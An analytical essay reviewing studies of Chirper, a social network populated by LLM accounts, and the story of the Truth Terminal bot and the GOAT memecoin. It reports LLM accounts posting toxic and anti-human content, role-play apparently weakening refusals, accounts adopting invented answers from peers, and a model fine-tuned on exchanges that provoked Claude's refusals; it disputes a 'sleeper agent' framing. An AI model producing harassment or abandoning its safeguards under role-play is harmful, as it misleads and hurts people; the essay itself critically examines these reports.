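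However, the feed cannot explain why Marta's first ties would favour English speakers or gardeners. Showing Marta familiar accounts only strengthens existing ties, whatever their language or subject. The model's own preference could explain the first ties, and so could search, since a query in Japanese returns posts in Japanese.

So tight groups alone are poor evidence that the models preferred similar company. The match between groups and languages is better evidence, but either search or preference could have produced it. Sorting by subject would be the best evidence of preference, but it is the weakest of the three findings.

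An experiment on another all-AI network suggests that changing a feed may have little effect. Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij of the University of Amsterdam filled a simulated platform with GPT-4o accounts and tried six remedies for polarisation, including putting the feed in chronological order and boosting diverse viewpoints. According to Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, some remedies had modest effects and others made matters worse. Törnberg attributes this to a loop in which content shapes who connects with whom, and those connections shape what everyone sees. Chirper had the same loop. Measuring its effect there would require giving half the accounts a feed of 20 random posts and leaving the other half's feeds unchanged.

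### Did accounts pick similar company or grow alike?

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show that researchers generally cannot tell homophily from influence by observing a network unless they make strong assumptions, such as that they have measured every trait that matters. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds shared surroundings as another source of confusion, because connected people are often exposed to the same things. Chirper's accounts had unusually similar surroundings. They read the same popular posts, and they could all start to write differently when the site changed its models.

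Hashemi and Macy compared accounts at the moment of following and found that an account was on average 1.91 times as similar to those it followed as to the rest. This suggests that some of the likeness existed before the follow. They describe the result as accounts being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts, but a ratio of similarity scores doesn't measure the likelihood of a follow. If the followed accounts scored 0.42 for similarity and the others 0.22, the ratio would be 1.91 whether likeness doubled the chance of a follow or multiplied it by ten.

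Fadaei and colleagues divided the year into blocks of about eight weeks and modelled which pairs of unconnected accounts became connected. In weeks 1 to 8, a gap of one standard deviation between two accounts' gender scores multiplied the odds of a new follow by 0.825. If pairs with the same score produced 1,000 new follows, an equal number of pairs one standard deviation apart would produce about 825.

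This preference was no longer detectable in weeks 9 to 16. In weeks 17 to 32 accounts slightly favoured those with different scores, and towards the end of the year the original preference returned. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that similarity matters most while a network is sparse. However, weeks 9 to 16 ran from late June to late August 2023, and the site switched to open-source models around July. A new model that behaved differently could have produced the same change, and the researchers list the switch among their study's limitations.

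If accounts stopped favouring similar ones in the summer, the way follows were recorded probably helps explain why the network stayed sorted by gender score. The records included no unfollows, so each week's network contained every earlier follow, and follows from the first two months stayed in it all year.

The main evidence for influence comes from Hashemi and Macy. The longer two accounts had been connected, the more alike their posts were, and this similarity rose sixfold over a year. Since accounts were also drifting away from their backstories, a natural reading is that they were becoming more like their neighbours instead. The same rise appeared among 4,805 accounts that had no backstory, so it can't be a delayed effect of neighbours having been given similar backstories.

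But the sixfold figure covers only neighbours. If all accounts on Chirper were becoming more alike, neighbours would too, even without influencing each other. Hashemi and Macy also found that an automatic detector recognised the posts as AI-written more easily as the year went on, which fits a general drift towards a shared style.

Averaging could add to the rise in similarity. Hashemi and Macy represent each account by the average vector of its posts, and an average of many posts varies much less than a single post. Suppose any two posts on the site have a similarity of 0.15 and otherwise differ at random. The averages of two accounts with 100 posts each would then have a similarity of about 0.95, more than six times as high, even if neither account had ever read the other. If the study's averages include all posts up to a given date, averaging caused some of the sixfold rise. A comparison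 with pairs of accounts that never connected would show how much.

Fadaei and colleagues tested influence more strictly. They checked whether an account's gender score moved from week to week towards the average score of the accounts it followed, after allowing for the account's usual level and for changes that affected everyone in a given week. Because Marta and the seed merchant might be influencing each other at the same time, the researchers used accounts that the merchant followed but Marta did not to isolate the merchant's influence on Marta.

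No reliable effect appeared before week 33. In weeks 33 to 40, a difference of one standard deviation in the followed accounts' average was associated with a shift of 0.07 standard deviations in the account's own level, and in weeks 41 to 48 with a shift of 0.25. The estimate for the last four weeks was too uncertain to use. Even in weeks 41 to 48, an account's tendency to return to its usual level was more than three times as strong, at 0.84.

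The two-step method works only if those distant accounts affect Marta solely through the merchant. This is hard to accept because Chirper's feed also showed popular, random and searched posts from accounts that Marta did not follow. The late rise in influence may be real, but the method can't establish that the influence spread through follow links. Some of the 2026 work on Moltbook also suggests the opposite about influence.

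Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an account's posts leaned liberal or conservative. Using the backstory alone, it scored 64.2 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69.2. For attitudes towards humans, the same additions raised it from 80.1 to 83.3. The neighbours' posts and opinions therefore added information beyond the backstory, but the gains were modest, and either homophily or influence would produce them.

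Hashemi and Macy also traced two hashtags. The account that started #AIRights had 71 followers, about twice the average, and 1,833 accounts later used the tag. The account that started #KillAllHumans had nine followers, and the tag reached 91 accounts. Hashemi and Macy take this as a first sign that a well-connected starter helps an idea to spread. Two hashtags are a very small sample, and the wording could matter as much as the starting point, since companies train their models to avoid calls for violence.

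### The shape of the network

Researchers compared the follow network with human networks and networks of random links. The clustering coefficient in the table is the share of an account's contacts who are connected to each other. The largest connected core is the biggest set of accounts that can all reach one another along follow links.

| Measure | Chirper | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
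| Clustering coefficient | 0.095 | 0.149 on Mastodon | Zhu and colleagues |
| Clustering coefficient | Above chance throughout the year | Randomly rewired networks | Fadaei and colleagues |
| Largest connected core | 76.4% of accounts | 26.2% on Mastodon | Zhu and colleagues |
| Average shortest path | 3.00 steps | 2.95 in a random network | Hashemi and Macy |
| Follows that are returned | 42.8% | Similar in human networks | Hashemi and Macy |

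Chirper had looser circles of friends and far fewer isolated pockets than Mastodon. The feed would tend to produce both, because every account regularly saw random posts, and a follow that starts from a random post usually connects strangers with no contacts in common.

Some of the difference in the size of the core may come from how Zhu and colleagues collected their data. They found many of the Chirper accounts by tracing follow and comment links from a starting set, which favours well-connected accounts, but found the Mastodon users through posts on a public timeline, where people with no followers are just as visible.

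Chirper's clustering also depended less on its most central accounts. When Zhu and colleagues removed the top 5%, clustering fell from 0.149 to 0.001 on Mastodon, but only from 0.095 to 0.060 on Chirper. This suggests that Chirper's smaller accounts had formed clusters among themselves, while Mastodon's clusters mostly formed around prominent accounts.

A clustering of 0.095 is low for a human network but high for a random one. The active accounts in Zhu and colleagues' data had about 29 followers each and followed about as many, in a network of nearly 66,000. If the links were random, two contacts of the same account would be connected less than 0.1% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues measured 9.5%.

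Researchers disagree about whether Chirper was a "small world", a network of tight clusters in which any two members are only a few steps apart. Hashemi and Macy conclude that it shows no clear sign of being one, because its average path of 3.00 steps hardly differs from the 2.95 of a random network. But short paths are half of the usual definition, and Fadaei and colleagues found the other half, clustering well above chance, so Chirper looks like a small world.

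The short paths are unsurprising. The average account in Hashemi and Macy's network had about 38 followers. If each account leads to 38 others, three steps lead to 38 × 38 × 38, or about 55,000 accounts, which is more than the whole network. The real reach is smaller because accounts share followers, but paths of about three steps are still to be expected.

The oddest feature of Chirper's network is a spike in the number of accounts with between 10 and 25 links. On human networks, the number of accounts falls steadily as the number of links rises. Hashemi and Macy found the spike for followers, accounts followed and mutual follows. They checked for removed users and scripted bots among these accounts, found nothing unusual and concluded that LLMs probably follow others differently from people. Earlier researchers had attributed similar spikes on networks of people and bots to the bots, so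 Hashemi and Macy hope the pattern could help detect LLM accounts.

In Fadaei and colleagues' data, the distribution of follows per account was close to the human pattern in the first part of the year, and a clear peak at middling numbers appeared only later. If the peak came from a peculiar way LLMs follow accounts, it should have been there from the start. Chirper's timetable could have created it instead. An account could react to at most three posts per turn, so accounts that had run for a similar number of turns would have made a similar number of follows. In that case the peak would not help much in finding LLM accounts on X, where each operator decides how often an account runs.

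## Chirper: what the accounts wrote, compared with people

Posts may be more useful than the follow network for telling LLM accounts from people. Zhu and colleagues compared 7.8 million posts and comments by 65,856 Chirper accounts with 16.1 million posts from 2024 on mastodon.social, the largest server in the Mastodon network. They report 117,000 Mastodon users in the abstract but 177,355 in the description of the data. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because they also write that 6,348 bot accounts made up 3.58% of the users, which fits only that figure.

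### Length, emoji and personal details

The bots in the table are Mastodon accounts that label themselves as bots.

| Measure | Chirper | People on Mastodon | Bots on Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of posts up to 80 tokens | 42.3 tokens | 29.9 tokens | 31.2 tokens |
| Share of an account's posts that give personal details | 42% | 23% | 21% |
| Details about location | 35.3% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
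| Details about health | 29.4% | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Details about a job | 21.3% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Details about age | 0.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

Chirper's posts were 1.41 times as long, in tokens, as people's posts on Mastodon. Zhu and colleagues report 1.36, but that is the ratio to posts by Mastodon's bots. Language may explain some of the difference. Japanese and Chinese made up 27% of the text on Chirper but only a few per cent of people's posts on Mastodon, and the tool used to count tokens tends to split both languages into more tokens than English with the same meaning.

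Emoji appeared in 23% of Chirper's posts and comments, compared with 3% of Mastodon's posts. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier study of LLM-written Instagram posts found fewer emoji than people use, so emoji use probably depends on the prompt.

The last four rows of the table are presumably percentages of only the posts that gave personal details, since the figure for people's posts that gave a location (31.6%) is higher than the figure for those that gave any personal details (23%).

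On Chirper, these details belong to invented characters. If Marta posts "My knees hurt on the stairs today", that counts as disclosing a health problem, even though no real person has it. Zhu and colleagues found that accounts tended to disclose the kinds of detail in their creators' descriptions, such as a job or a location. They suggest that moderators could use this pattern to work out what a creator had asked for.

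*Are you in a Masquerade?* supports that idea. In 58% of Chirper posts, at least one of five keywords also appeared in the account's self-description, compared with 33% for older Twitter bots and 10% for people. Posts by the same Chirper account were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.32 for people. This isn't surprising, since every prompt includes the character.

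Events outside the site had much less effect. Around 24 June 2023, during the crisis over the Wagner mercenary group, posts tagged #Russia on Twitter rose from about 500,000 a day to nearly 3.5 million. On Chirper they stayed at about 110 a day, even though the accounts had instructions to search for the latest trends.

### Mentions of accounts that did not exist

Chirper's accounts mentioned others in 31.3% of their posts and comments, compared with 3.3% on Mastodon. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 81% of the Chirper text was comments, while Mastodon's public timeline normally leaves out replies to other people, where most mentions occur.

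Zhu and colleagues also checked mentions of Chirper accounts that were not already in their dataset. Of these 232,858 mentions, 232,468 (99.83%) were of accounts whose profile pages did not exist. They write that 99.83% of the mentions on Chirper were false, but that percentage leaves out every mention of an account already in the dataset.

As a share of all mentions, the figure is far lower, at most about 10%, because about 2.4 million posts and comments contained at least one mention. The share could be higher if the 232,858 are different names, since accounts could have repeated the same false name. Some of the missing accounts may also have existed once and been deleted.

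Zhu and colleagues checked 100 of these mentions by hand and describe two common faults. One is a missing space. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a model may write "@marta" and continue the sentence without a gap, and the site then treats the text that follows as part of the name. The other is a long string of characters that Zhu and colleagues call random. Their example begins with "u65e5" and ends with "ff0cu", but 65e5 is the Unicode number for 日, a common character in both languages, and ff0c is the number for their comma. The string was probably ordinary text that some program had turned into codes. Both faults look more like formatting errors, although Zhu and colleagues' word for the mentions, "hallucinated", suggests that the models imagined other accounts.

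### Toxic posts and two figures of 31%

Most research on abuse on Chirper uses Perspective, a Google tool that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and counts a post as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Zhu and colleagues found that 1.3% of the posts and comments in their data were toxic by this measure. Using an OpenAI moderation tool, they also found that 1.5% were harassing, compared with 0.4% for Mastodon's bots. The most common kinds of abuse on Chirper were largely the same as among people on Mastodon.

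Two studies report a figure of 31%, but they counted different things:

- Hashemi and Macy found that 9,813 of about 32,000 accounts had written at least one toxic post. This includes accounts whose creators wanted them to be unpleasant.
- Zhu and colleagues looked only at the 55,928 accounts whose creators had written harmless descriptions. Of these, 17,340 had posted something abusive.

Both figures depend heavily on how much each account wrote. The accounts in Zhu and colleagues' data averaged 118 posts and comments. If the tools wrongly flagged 3 texts in every 1,000, about 30% of accounts of that size would have at least one false flag (1 − 0.997¹¹⁸). Errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the tools flagged an average of 4.87% of what the 17,340 accounts wrote. Still, the result does not show that 31% of harmless characters turned abusive.

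The creator's description still mattered a great deal. Accounts with harmless descriptions made up 85% of all accounts but wrote 44% of the harassing posts and comments. The other 15% wrote about seven times as many per account.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* reports that over 99% of accounts were benign between April and June 2023. This probably doesn't contradict either 31% figure, because the paper defines a toxic account in two ways. One definition counts any account that ever posted something toxic, and the other uses the average toxicity score of all the account's posts. An account with one vicious post and fifty polite ones is toxic only by the first definition, and the 99% figure probably uses the second.

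The same paper sorts the toxic behaviour into types. Sexual harassment made up 38.5%, threats 21.4%, trolling 13.7% and hatred of particular groups 6.3%. A few accounts did almost all the trolling. Hashemi and Macy looked at all toxic posts together and found that most came from accounts that were only moderately toxic.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* reports that an LLM refused when asked directly for racist posts. Accounts on Chirper wrote such posts anyway, but the researchers could not see the full prompts that had led to them. Playing a character may have made the model less likely to refuse.

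Toxicity doesn't seem to have been a good way to get attention. Toxic accounts received somewhat more likes, views and comments than others, but 80% of them did slightly better with their non-toxic posts.

On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. But 83% of all abusive comments appeared under posts that were not abusive, so most of them could not have copied abuse directly from the post they replied to. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) studies the link between toxic posts and toxic replies by treating posts as stimuli and comments as responses. It infers what an account was exposed to from the account's visible interactions. Accounts reacted to only a few of the posts in their feeds, so this method probably misses most of what they read.

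Hashemi and Macy also tested a simple remedy. They asked 500 accounts with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. They first told half of the accounts to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions, and these accounts were 43% less willing to share it (the paper's introduction has 42%).

Hashemi and Macy stress that this result is about stated willingness, and they did not check what the accounts posted afterwards. The instruction also makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers hope for. A better test would add the sentence to the prompt that accounts receive before every post and count the toxic posts over the following month.

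### Politics

Hashemi and Macy collected 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political words. GPT-4o mini classified each post three times, posing as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate. They used the majority classification, and two people settled the cases without one. Most of the posts were not political. Of the 66,281 that were, 64% were liberal, 25% conservative and 11% moderate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the exercise on 5,000 posts, it agreed about 95% of the time, so the result doesn't depend much on which model classified the posts.

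Chirper scored 0.78 for polarisation, against 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks, even though its accounts sorted themselves by politics much less than people do. The score measures how far the accounts that someone follows are from an even political split. But 84% of the accounts in this part of the study were liberal. If the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a completely one-sided one, an account that followed others at random would score about 0.69, so most of the apparent polarisation comes from the shortage of conservatives.

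Conservative posts were moderately more toxic than liberal ones (by 0.46 standard deviations). I would be careful with this finding. People wrote many of the political characters, and "President Trump" was a recognisable topic among the backstories. A model asked to play a conservative may produce a caricature, and GPT-4o mini may also have been more likely to classify an angry post as conservative.

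### Could a detector recognise the posts?

Sapling, a commercial detector, recognised Chirper's posts more easily as the year went on. Hashemi and Macy gave it 100 posts from each day. They report a total of 383,000 posts, but 100 a day for 13 months is only about 40,000. Zhu and colleagues tried seven detection methods and found that none worked well.

Zhu and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen Chirper post as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human post. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best of the seven methods scored 0.667 according to the paper's table, though the text names one that scored 0.653 as the best. Three methods scored between 0.37 and 0.43, which Zhu and colleagues call worse than random. These methods' ratings still contain information, since reversing those of the method at 0.37 would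 give a score of 0.63.

These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions in different ways:

- **The detector.** Zhu and colleagues used methods that need no training. Each one measures how predictable a post is to GPT-2 XL, an LLM from 2019. Sapling is a finished product built for the task.
- **The comparison.** Zhu and colleagues tried to separate Chirper's posts from Mastodon posts written in 2024, some of which may have been AI-written themselves. Hashemi and Macy mainly compared Chirper with itself over time, and checked Sapling on human posts from a collection of news tweets published in 2017.
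- **The period.** Zhu and colleagues pooled all their posts, so a rise during the year would not show up in their scores.

Short posts also make detection hard. Over 99% of the posts had fewer than 200 tokens, and the same methods had scored 0.2 to 0.3 higher on news articles and other long texts. But length is only part of the problem, because the methods scored only around 0.6 even on posts of more than 100 tokens.

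Hashemi and Macy suggest that the posts became easier to recognise because the accounts reinforced each other's style. A change of model could have had the same effect, and the record of which models Chirper used is poor. Fadaei and colleagues write that the site mainly ran on Claude 3.7 during their study, which ended in April 2024, but Anthropic didn't release that model until February 2025. One test would be to look at what accounts posted in their first few days. If posts by new accounts also became easier to recognise over the year, a change of model is a more likely cause than the accounts' influence on each other.

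Two other attempts at detection had better results. In *Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content*, Luo (2023) trained a detector on 1,000 tweets, half written by people and half by GPT-2. It labelled 97% of Chirper posts about achromatopsia (a form of colour blindness) and 100% of those about hip-hop as AI-written. But Luo does not report results for new human posts, and a detector that labelled everything as AI-written would have scored 100% on both topics.

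*Are you in a Masquerade?* tested two older detection methods that judge an account partly by its profile. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only 0.05 and 0.03 lower than on traditional bots. The researchers attribute the drop to how easily an LLM can write a full and realistic profile.

### Luo's self-awareness tests

Luo also tested whether Chirper's accounts were self-aware, using ten accounts created for the purpose and 100 trials per test.

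In Luo's version of the mirror test, an account wrote a text and then had to choose which of two texts it was more likely to have written. The accounts were right 98% of the time. In the published example, the account describes a girl flying a kite. The next message repeats that description word for word, including its hashtags, alongside a single sentence by another writer. The original description was still in the conversation, so the model only had to find the matching text. Showing each account an old post that was no longer in its prompt would have been a much better test.

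A similar test with short conversations produced 72% correct answers. This was not significantly above the 70% pass mark Luo had set, though it was well above the 50% that guessing would produce. In a test of improving an earlier reply, only 5% of attempts met all five criteria required to pass.

The accounts did very well on two kinds of puzzle about false beliefs. In one, Bob puts apples in the pantry, Lisa moves them to the refrigerator while he is away, and the account has to say where Bob will look. The accounts got 88% of these right, and 100% of a similar set about containers with unexpected contents. Psychologists have used both kinds for decades, so the training text probably contained many versions with other names and objects. Luo concludes that the accounts showed some self-awareness but leaves open whether they were conscious. The tests don't support the claim of self-awareness,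 since a model with no notion of itself could pass them by matching text and completing familiar puzzles.

### What did "#KillAllHumans" mean?

Humans were the seventh most popular topic on Chirper, according to Hashemi and Macy. Posts about humans contained less joy than other posts and a little more anger, disgust and fear, but the largest increase was in optimism. Accounts used both #SaveHumanity and #KillAllHumans.

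Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini rate each of these posts as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) towards humans, then averaged the ratings for each account. The averages bunched at the two extremes, which they take as a sign of polarisation. Some bunching would occur even without polarisation, because an account with a single post about humans can only score −1, 0 or 1.

A hostile hashtag could express an attitude, meaning that the account would be hostile to humans in many situations, whatever its feed contained. It could also be part of a role the creator gave the account, or the account could have copied it from others.

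The evidence that the accounts had a hostile attitude is weak. Nobody tested whether the accounts that used the tag were hostile in other contexts. In the test of toxic posts, adding one sentence made accounts much less likely to repeat what they had written, which suggests that their hostility was shallow.

There is better evidence that the accounts were playing a role. An account's backstory alone predicted fairly well whether it was for or against humans, and information about its neighbours added little. The phrase "kill all humans" is also an old joke from the robot Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, and on Chirper the hashtag referred to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration".

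But copying probably played a part too. Hashemi and Macy list #KillAllHumans among the topics least related to the backstories. Its use peaked in July 2023 and March 2024, at about the same times as #AIRights, so something on the site may have set off both.

Another of Luo's experiments suggests how easily accounts copied each other. Luo asked eight accounts ten questions, such as the name of the eighth planet discovered in the Andromeda galaxy, after which another account gave an invented answer, such as "Zephyron". With no other rules in place, the eight accounts adopted the invented answers in 79 of 80 cases. When Luo presented the questions as a quiz with prizes and penalties, they did so in fewer than half. Accepting an invented answer differs from adopting a slogan, but in both cases the model continues from what another account has just written.

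Only 91 accounts, about 0.3% of those in the study, ever used #KillAllHumans, which is odd if copying was so easy. I think the most likely explanation is that a few accounts used it in character and a few dozen others picked it up. Researchers could test this with Chirper's logs. If most of the 91 had the hashtag in their feeds just before they first used it, they probably copied it. If not, the next step would be to check their backstories.

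## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Chirper's accounts wrote for each other, so a strange hashtag there had no financial effect, but Truth Terminal posted on X, where its fans included people with money. In October 2024, a stranger created a crypto token called GOAT based on one of the bot's jokes, and within days people were calling the bot the first AI millionaire.

### Two copies of Claude and a joke religion

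Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, spent many evenings in early 2024 talking to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. He coaxed it away from its usual role as a helpful assistant, and its replies got steadily stranger. He told the newsletter Pirate Wires in 2025 that he had two copies of the model talk to each other instead to free up his evenings.

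A script passed each copy's output to the other. One copy had a prompt full of talk about consciousness. The other played a computer's command line, and Ayrey's instructions invited it to "explore its curiosity without limits", as the crypto news site Unchained reports. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on GreaterWrong (a site for reading the forum LessWrong), adds that the prompt offered Ctrl+C as a safe word and promised that Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous. Ayrey never stepped in, and on 19 March he opened a website for the conversations, the Infinite Backrooms.

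The reconstruction also claims that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude on material from 4chan. Pirate Wires describes only prompting, which is more plausible because Anthropic did not let customers fine-tune Opus.

The Backrooms eventually held about 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey estimates that a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist and Buddhist ideas. In one conversation the models invented a religion around Goatse, a shock image from about 1999 of a man stretching his anus with both hands. Their "Goatse Gospels" taught that contemplating the picture brings insight into the nature of existence. The drift towards Eastern religion is probably better evidence of how Claude behaves than the Goatse religion is, because it happened thousands of times. The Goatse religion became important because Ayrey noticed it and thought the joke would spread.

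On 20 April he published a paper about it, drafted with Claude Opus. The paper introduced the word "LLMtheism" for belief systems that LLMs produce. He later called it "a shitpost of a research paper" in a post that IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes.

### The model behind the account

Ayrey then wanted a model of himself that could keep talking to Claude without him. He fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta had published, on his own exchanges with Claude. Because of a mistake in his code, most of the training text came from moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. The model therefore imitated Ayrey at his most provocative. Pirate Wires likens it to the teenager who had grown up on the internet forums of the early 2000s.

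According to the reconstruction, the training text was about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. Ayrey told CIP it was perhaps 500 megabytes. If both figures were right, the average conversation would be about as long as two novels, so the model probably learned from much more than those 500 conversations.

ForkLog, citing Ayrey, and the reconstruction both identify the underlying model as Llama 3.1, but Meta did not release it until 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, published that July, names the older Llama 3. Ayrey may have changed models over the summer, in which case the model that negotiated for money in July was not the one that endorsed GOAT in October.

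For its first three weeks on X, the account did not mention Goatse. On 5 July it announced that it would now get its information from a 4chan board, and three days later it brought up Goatse in reply to a question about "deep shitposts". The reconstruction calls this an example of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. I don't think the comparison works, because a model trained on a paper about Goatse was likely to mention it eventually. Ayrey was also choosing which posts to publish, so the three weeks without Goatse may reflect his choices rather than the model's.

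### What Ayrey approved

The model's prompt looked like a computer terminal, and the model posted by writing the command "twitter post" followed by the text. The prompt also included a reminder, in capitals, that the model sometimes got stuck on one train of thought and should return to Twitter.

Ayrey decided which of the model's posts to publish. In mid-July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). ChainCatcher reported that month that he reviewed the model's posts and released some of them. In October, ForkLog reported that he approved the posts and decided whom the bot interacted with. A note that X users attached to a post on 20 October, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), described the bot's writing as "curated and posted by its human creator".

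On 21 October Ayrey wrote that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not "inject messaging into its prompting". The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes both statements. Both are consistent with him choosing among the drafts, but IQ.wiki's page, written the next day, describes the account as running "without human involvement".

The "yet" in his July post suggests that he planned to give up this control, but he never announced in later statements that he had. In March 2025 he still mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet." The change he did describe was a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges about crypto, which restricted it further.

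Choosing which drafts to post can affect an account's content as much as writing them. Suppose a model endorses a token in one draft out of five on average, and its operator reads five drafts before picking one. The chance that at least one is an endorsement is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The operator can therefore usually post an endorsement if he wants to, and can almost always post something else instead. Without Ayrey's rejected drafts, outsiders can't tell how likely the model was to endorse GOAT.

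### Andreessen's $50,000

On 8 July 2024 Ayrey posted a picture of what the bot would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal" and began negotiating with the bot in public.

The bot asked for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Its plans included a cryptocurrency and a film about the "Goatse Singularity". Andreessen offered a one-time, unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* places the conversation on a Wednesday, which would be the 10th, and reports that Ayrey confirmed receiving the money.

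The bot had listed a cryptocurrency among its plans in its posts before Andreessen offered it the grant, although Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) write in *Truth Terminal* that the grant sparked its ambition to launch a token.

Protos points out that Andreessen was really giving the money to Ayrey, who ran the program and could switch it off. It argues that both men were playing up a good story. The bot did not use the money to launch a token. Over the next three months it preached about Goatse and, according to the reconstruction, mentioned its plan for a token only once, under the name TRUTH.

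### How GOAT began

GOAT came from Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain within minutes. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction gives the times of the posts that led up to the endorsement:

- **10 October, 10:11 p.m.** The bot posts about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus.
- **11:17 p.m.** An X user brings up a new token with almost the same name and the ticker GOAT.
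- **11 October, 1:16 a.m.** Ayrey asks the bot whether it endorses the token and would buy any.
- **1:28 a.m.** The bot endorses it.

Know Your Meme dates the endorsement to 10 October, probably because it uses a US time zone. Unchained writes that the token appeared a few hours after the first post, but according to the reconstruction, the gap was at most 66 minutes.

Ayrey's question began "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin" ("degens" is slang for reckless crypto traders). The bot told them to go further and build a "goatse metaverse", where it would buy a house. Ayrey had raised the subject twelve minutes before the endorsement, so The Information is wrong to call it unprompted if that means he had not. Malwa (2024) blames the traders in the headline, *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*. They showed the bot the token,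 but Ayrey asked the question and controlled the reply.

The story that an AI had created the coin spread quickly, helped by the token's page on Pump.fun, which called GOAT "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal". Arthur Hayes, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, repeated the story, according to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*.

On 13 October, Ayrey had corrected the claim that the bot created the token, writing that somebody else made it and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". On 21 October he wrote of a "strong pull" towards letting the bot make blockchain transactions, which implies that it couldn't do so when GOAT appeared. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* calls even the phrase "AI agent memecoin" only half true, because Ayrey approved the posts.

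### The rise and fall of the price

GOAT had about a billion tokens, so a price of $0.15 corresponds to a market capitalisation of $150 million. It had passed that level by 14 October. On 16 October it reached $346 million before falling to about $268 million, and The Information reported that it passed $500 million within ten days of launch.

On the night of 20 October, the price fell from $0.40 to $0.20 and then recovered to $0.33, according to Hoang's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (2024). The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reports another 17% fall four days later and gives the new price as $0.066. That figure must be a misprint, because a 17% fall could not have brought the price down that far.

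The price then rose again, and GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at $1.3 billion that November. By the end of 2025 the token had lost more than 90% of that value.

### What a $300 million market capitalisation means

In mid-October Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put GOAT's market capitalisation at just under $300 million. That figure is the latest trade price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, including those that early buyers had bought for less than a cent. Buyers had paid less than that in total, and holders could not have sold all their tokens for that much.

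Much of the trading took place in liquidity pools, which are stocks of two currencies that a program will exchange for each other at any time. On 16 October, Unchained reported that GOAT's two busiest pools contained about $5.6 million in total. Pools usually hold equal values of each currency, so about $2.8 million of that would be in SOL, Solana's own currency, available to pay people who wanted to sell GOAT.

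If a single pool held 10 million GOAT and $2.8 million in SOL, dividing the SOL's value by the number of GOAT would give a price of $0.28, and the market capitalisation of all 1 billion tokens would be $280 million. Apart from fees, the program sets each trade so that the amount of GOAT multiplied by the amount of SOL stays the same.

Suppose someone buys $100,000 of GOAT. The pool then holds $2.9 million in SOL, so its GOAT has to fall to 10 million × 2.8 ÷ 2.9, or 9.66 million. The new price is 2.9 ÷ 9.66, or $0.30. The $100,000 purchase has raised the market capitalisation from $280 million to $300 million.

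Selling GOAT lowers its price. The bot's wallet held about 1.9 million GOAT, worth $532,000 at $0.28 each. If Ayrey had sold them into the original pool, he would have received about $447,000, and the sale would have reduced the market capitalisation by $82 million. If the owners of all 990 million tokens outside the pool had sold at once, they would have received less than $2.8 million in total, about a quarter of a cent per token.

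Holders could make more by selling slowly than by selling all at once, because new buyers kept adding money. GOAT's trading volume was $120 million in one day, although this counts the same money each time it changes hands. Some people surely made large profits, but those profits came from later buyers' money.

The "AI millionaire" was a millionaire only on paper. Within about ten days, reports valued the wallet's GOAT at $300,000, $526,000 and $832,000, though it seems to have held the same 1.9 million tokens throughout. Those tokens alone would be worth $1 million at a price of about $0.52. The Daily Dot found that the bot had received them as donations from memecoin traders, not earned them by trading.

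### What the public ledger proves

A blockchain is a public list of transfers that shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses for each one. An address works like an account number without a name. Whoever knows its private key, a long secret number, can spend the money it holds.

| Step | Who did it | What the ledger shows | What rests on other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
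| Wrote the joke | Two copies of Claude, in a conversation Ayrey set up | Nothing | The published conversations and Ayrey's account of them |
| Gave the money | Andreessen | Bitcoin going to the address the bot had posted | That Andreessen sent it |
| Made the token | An anonymous person | An address beginning EZX7c created it | That this person was not Ayrey |
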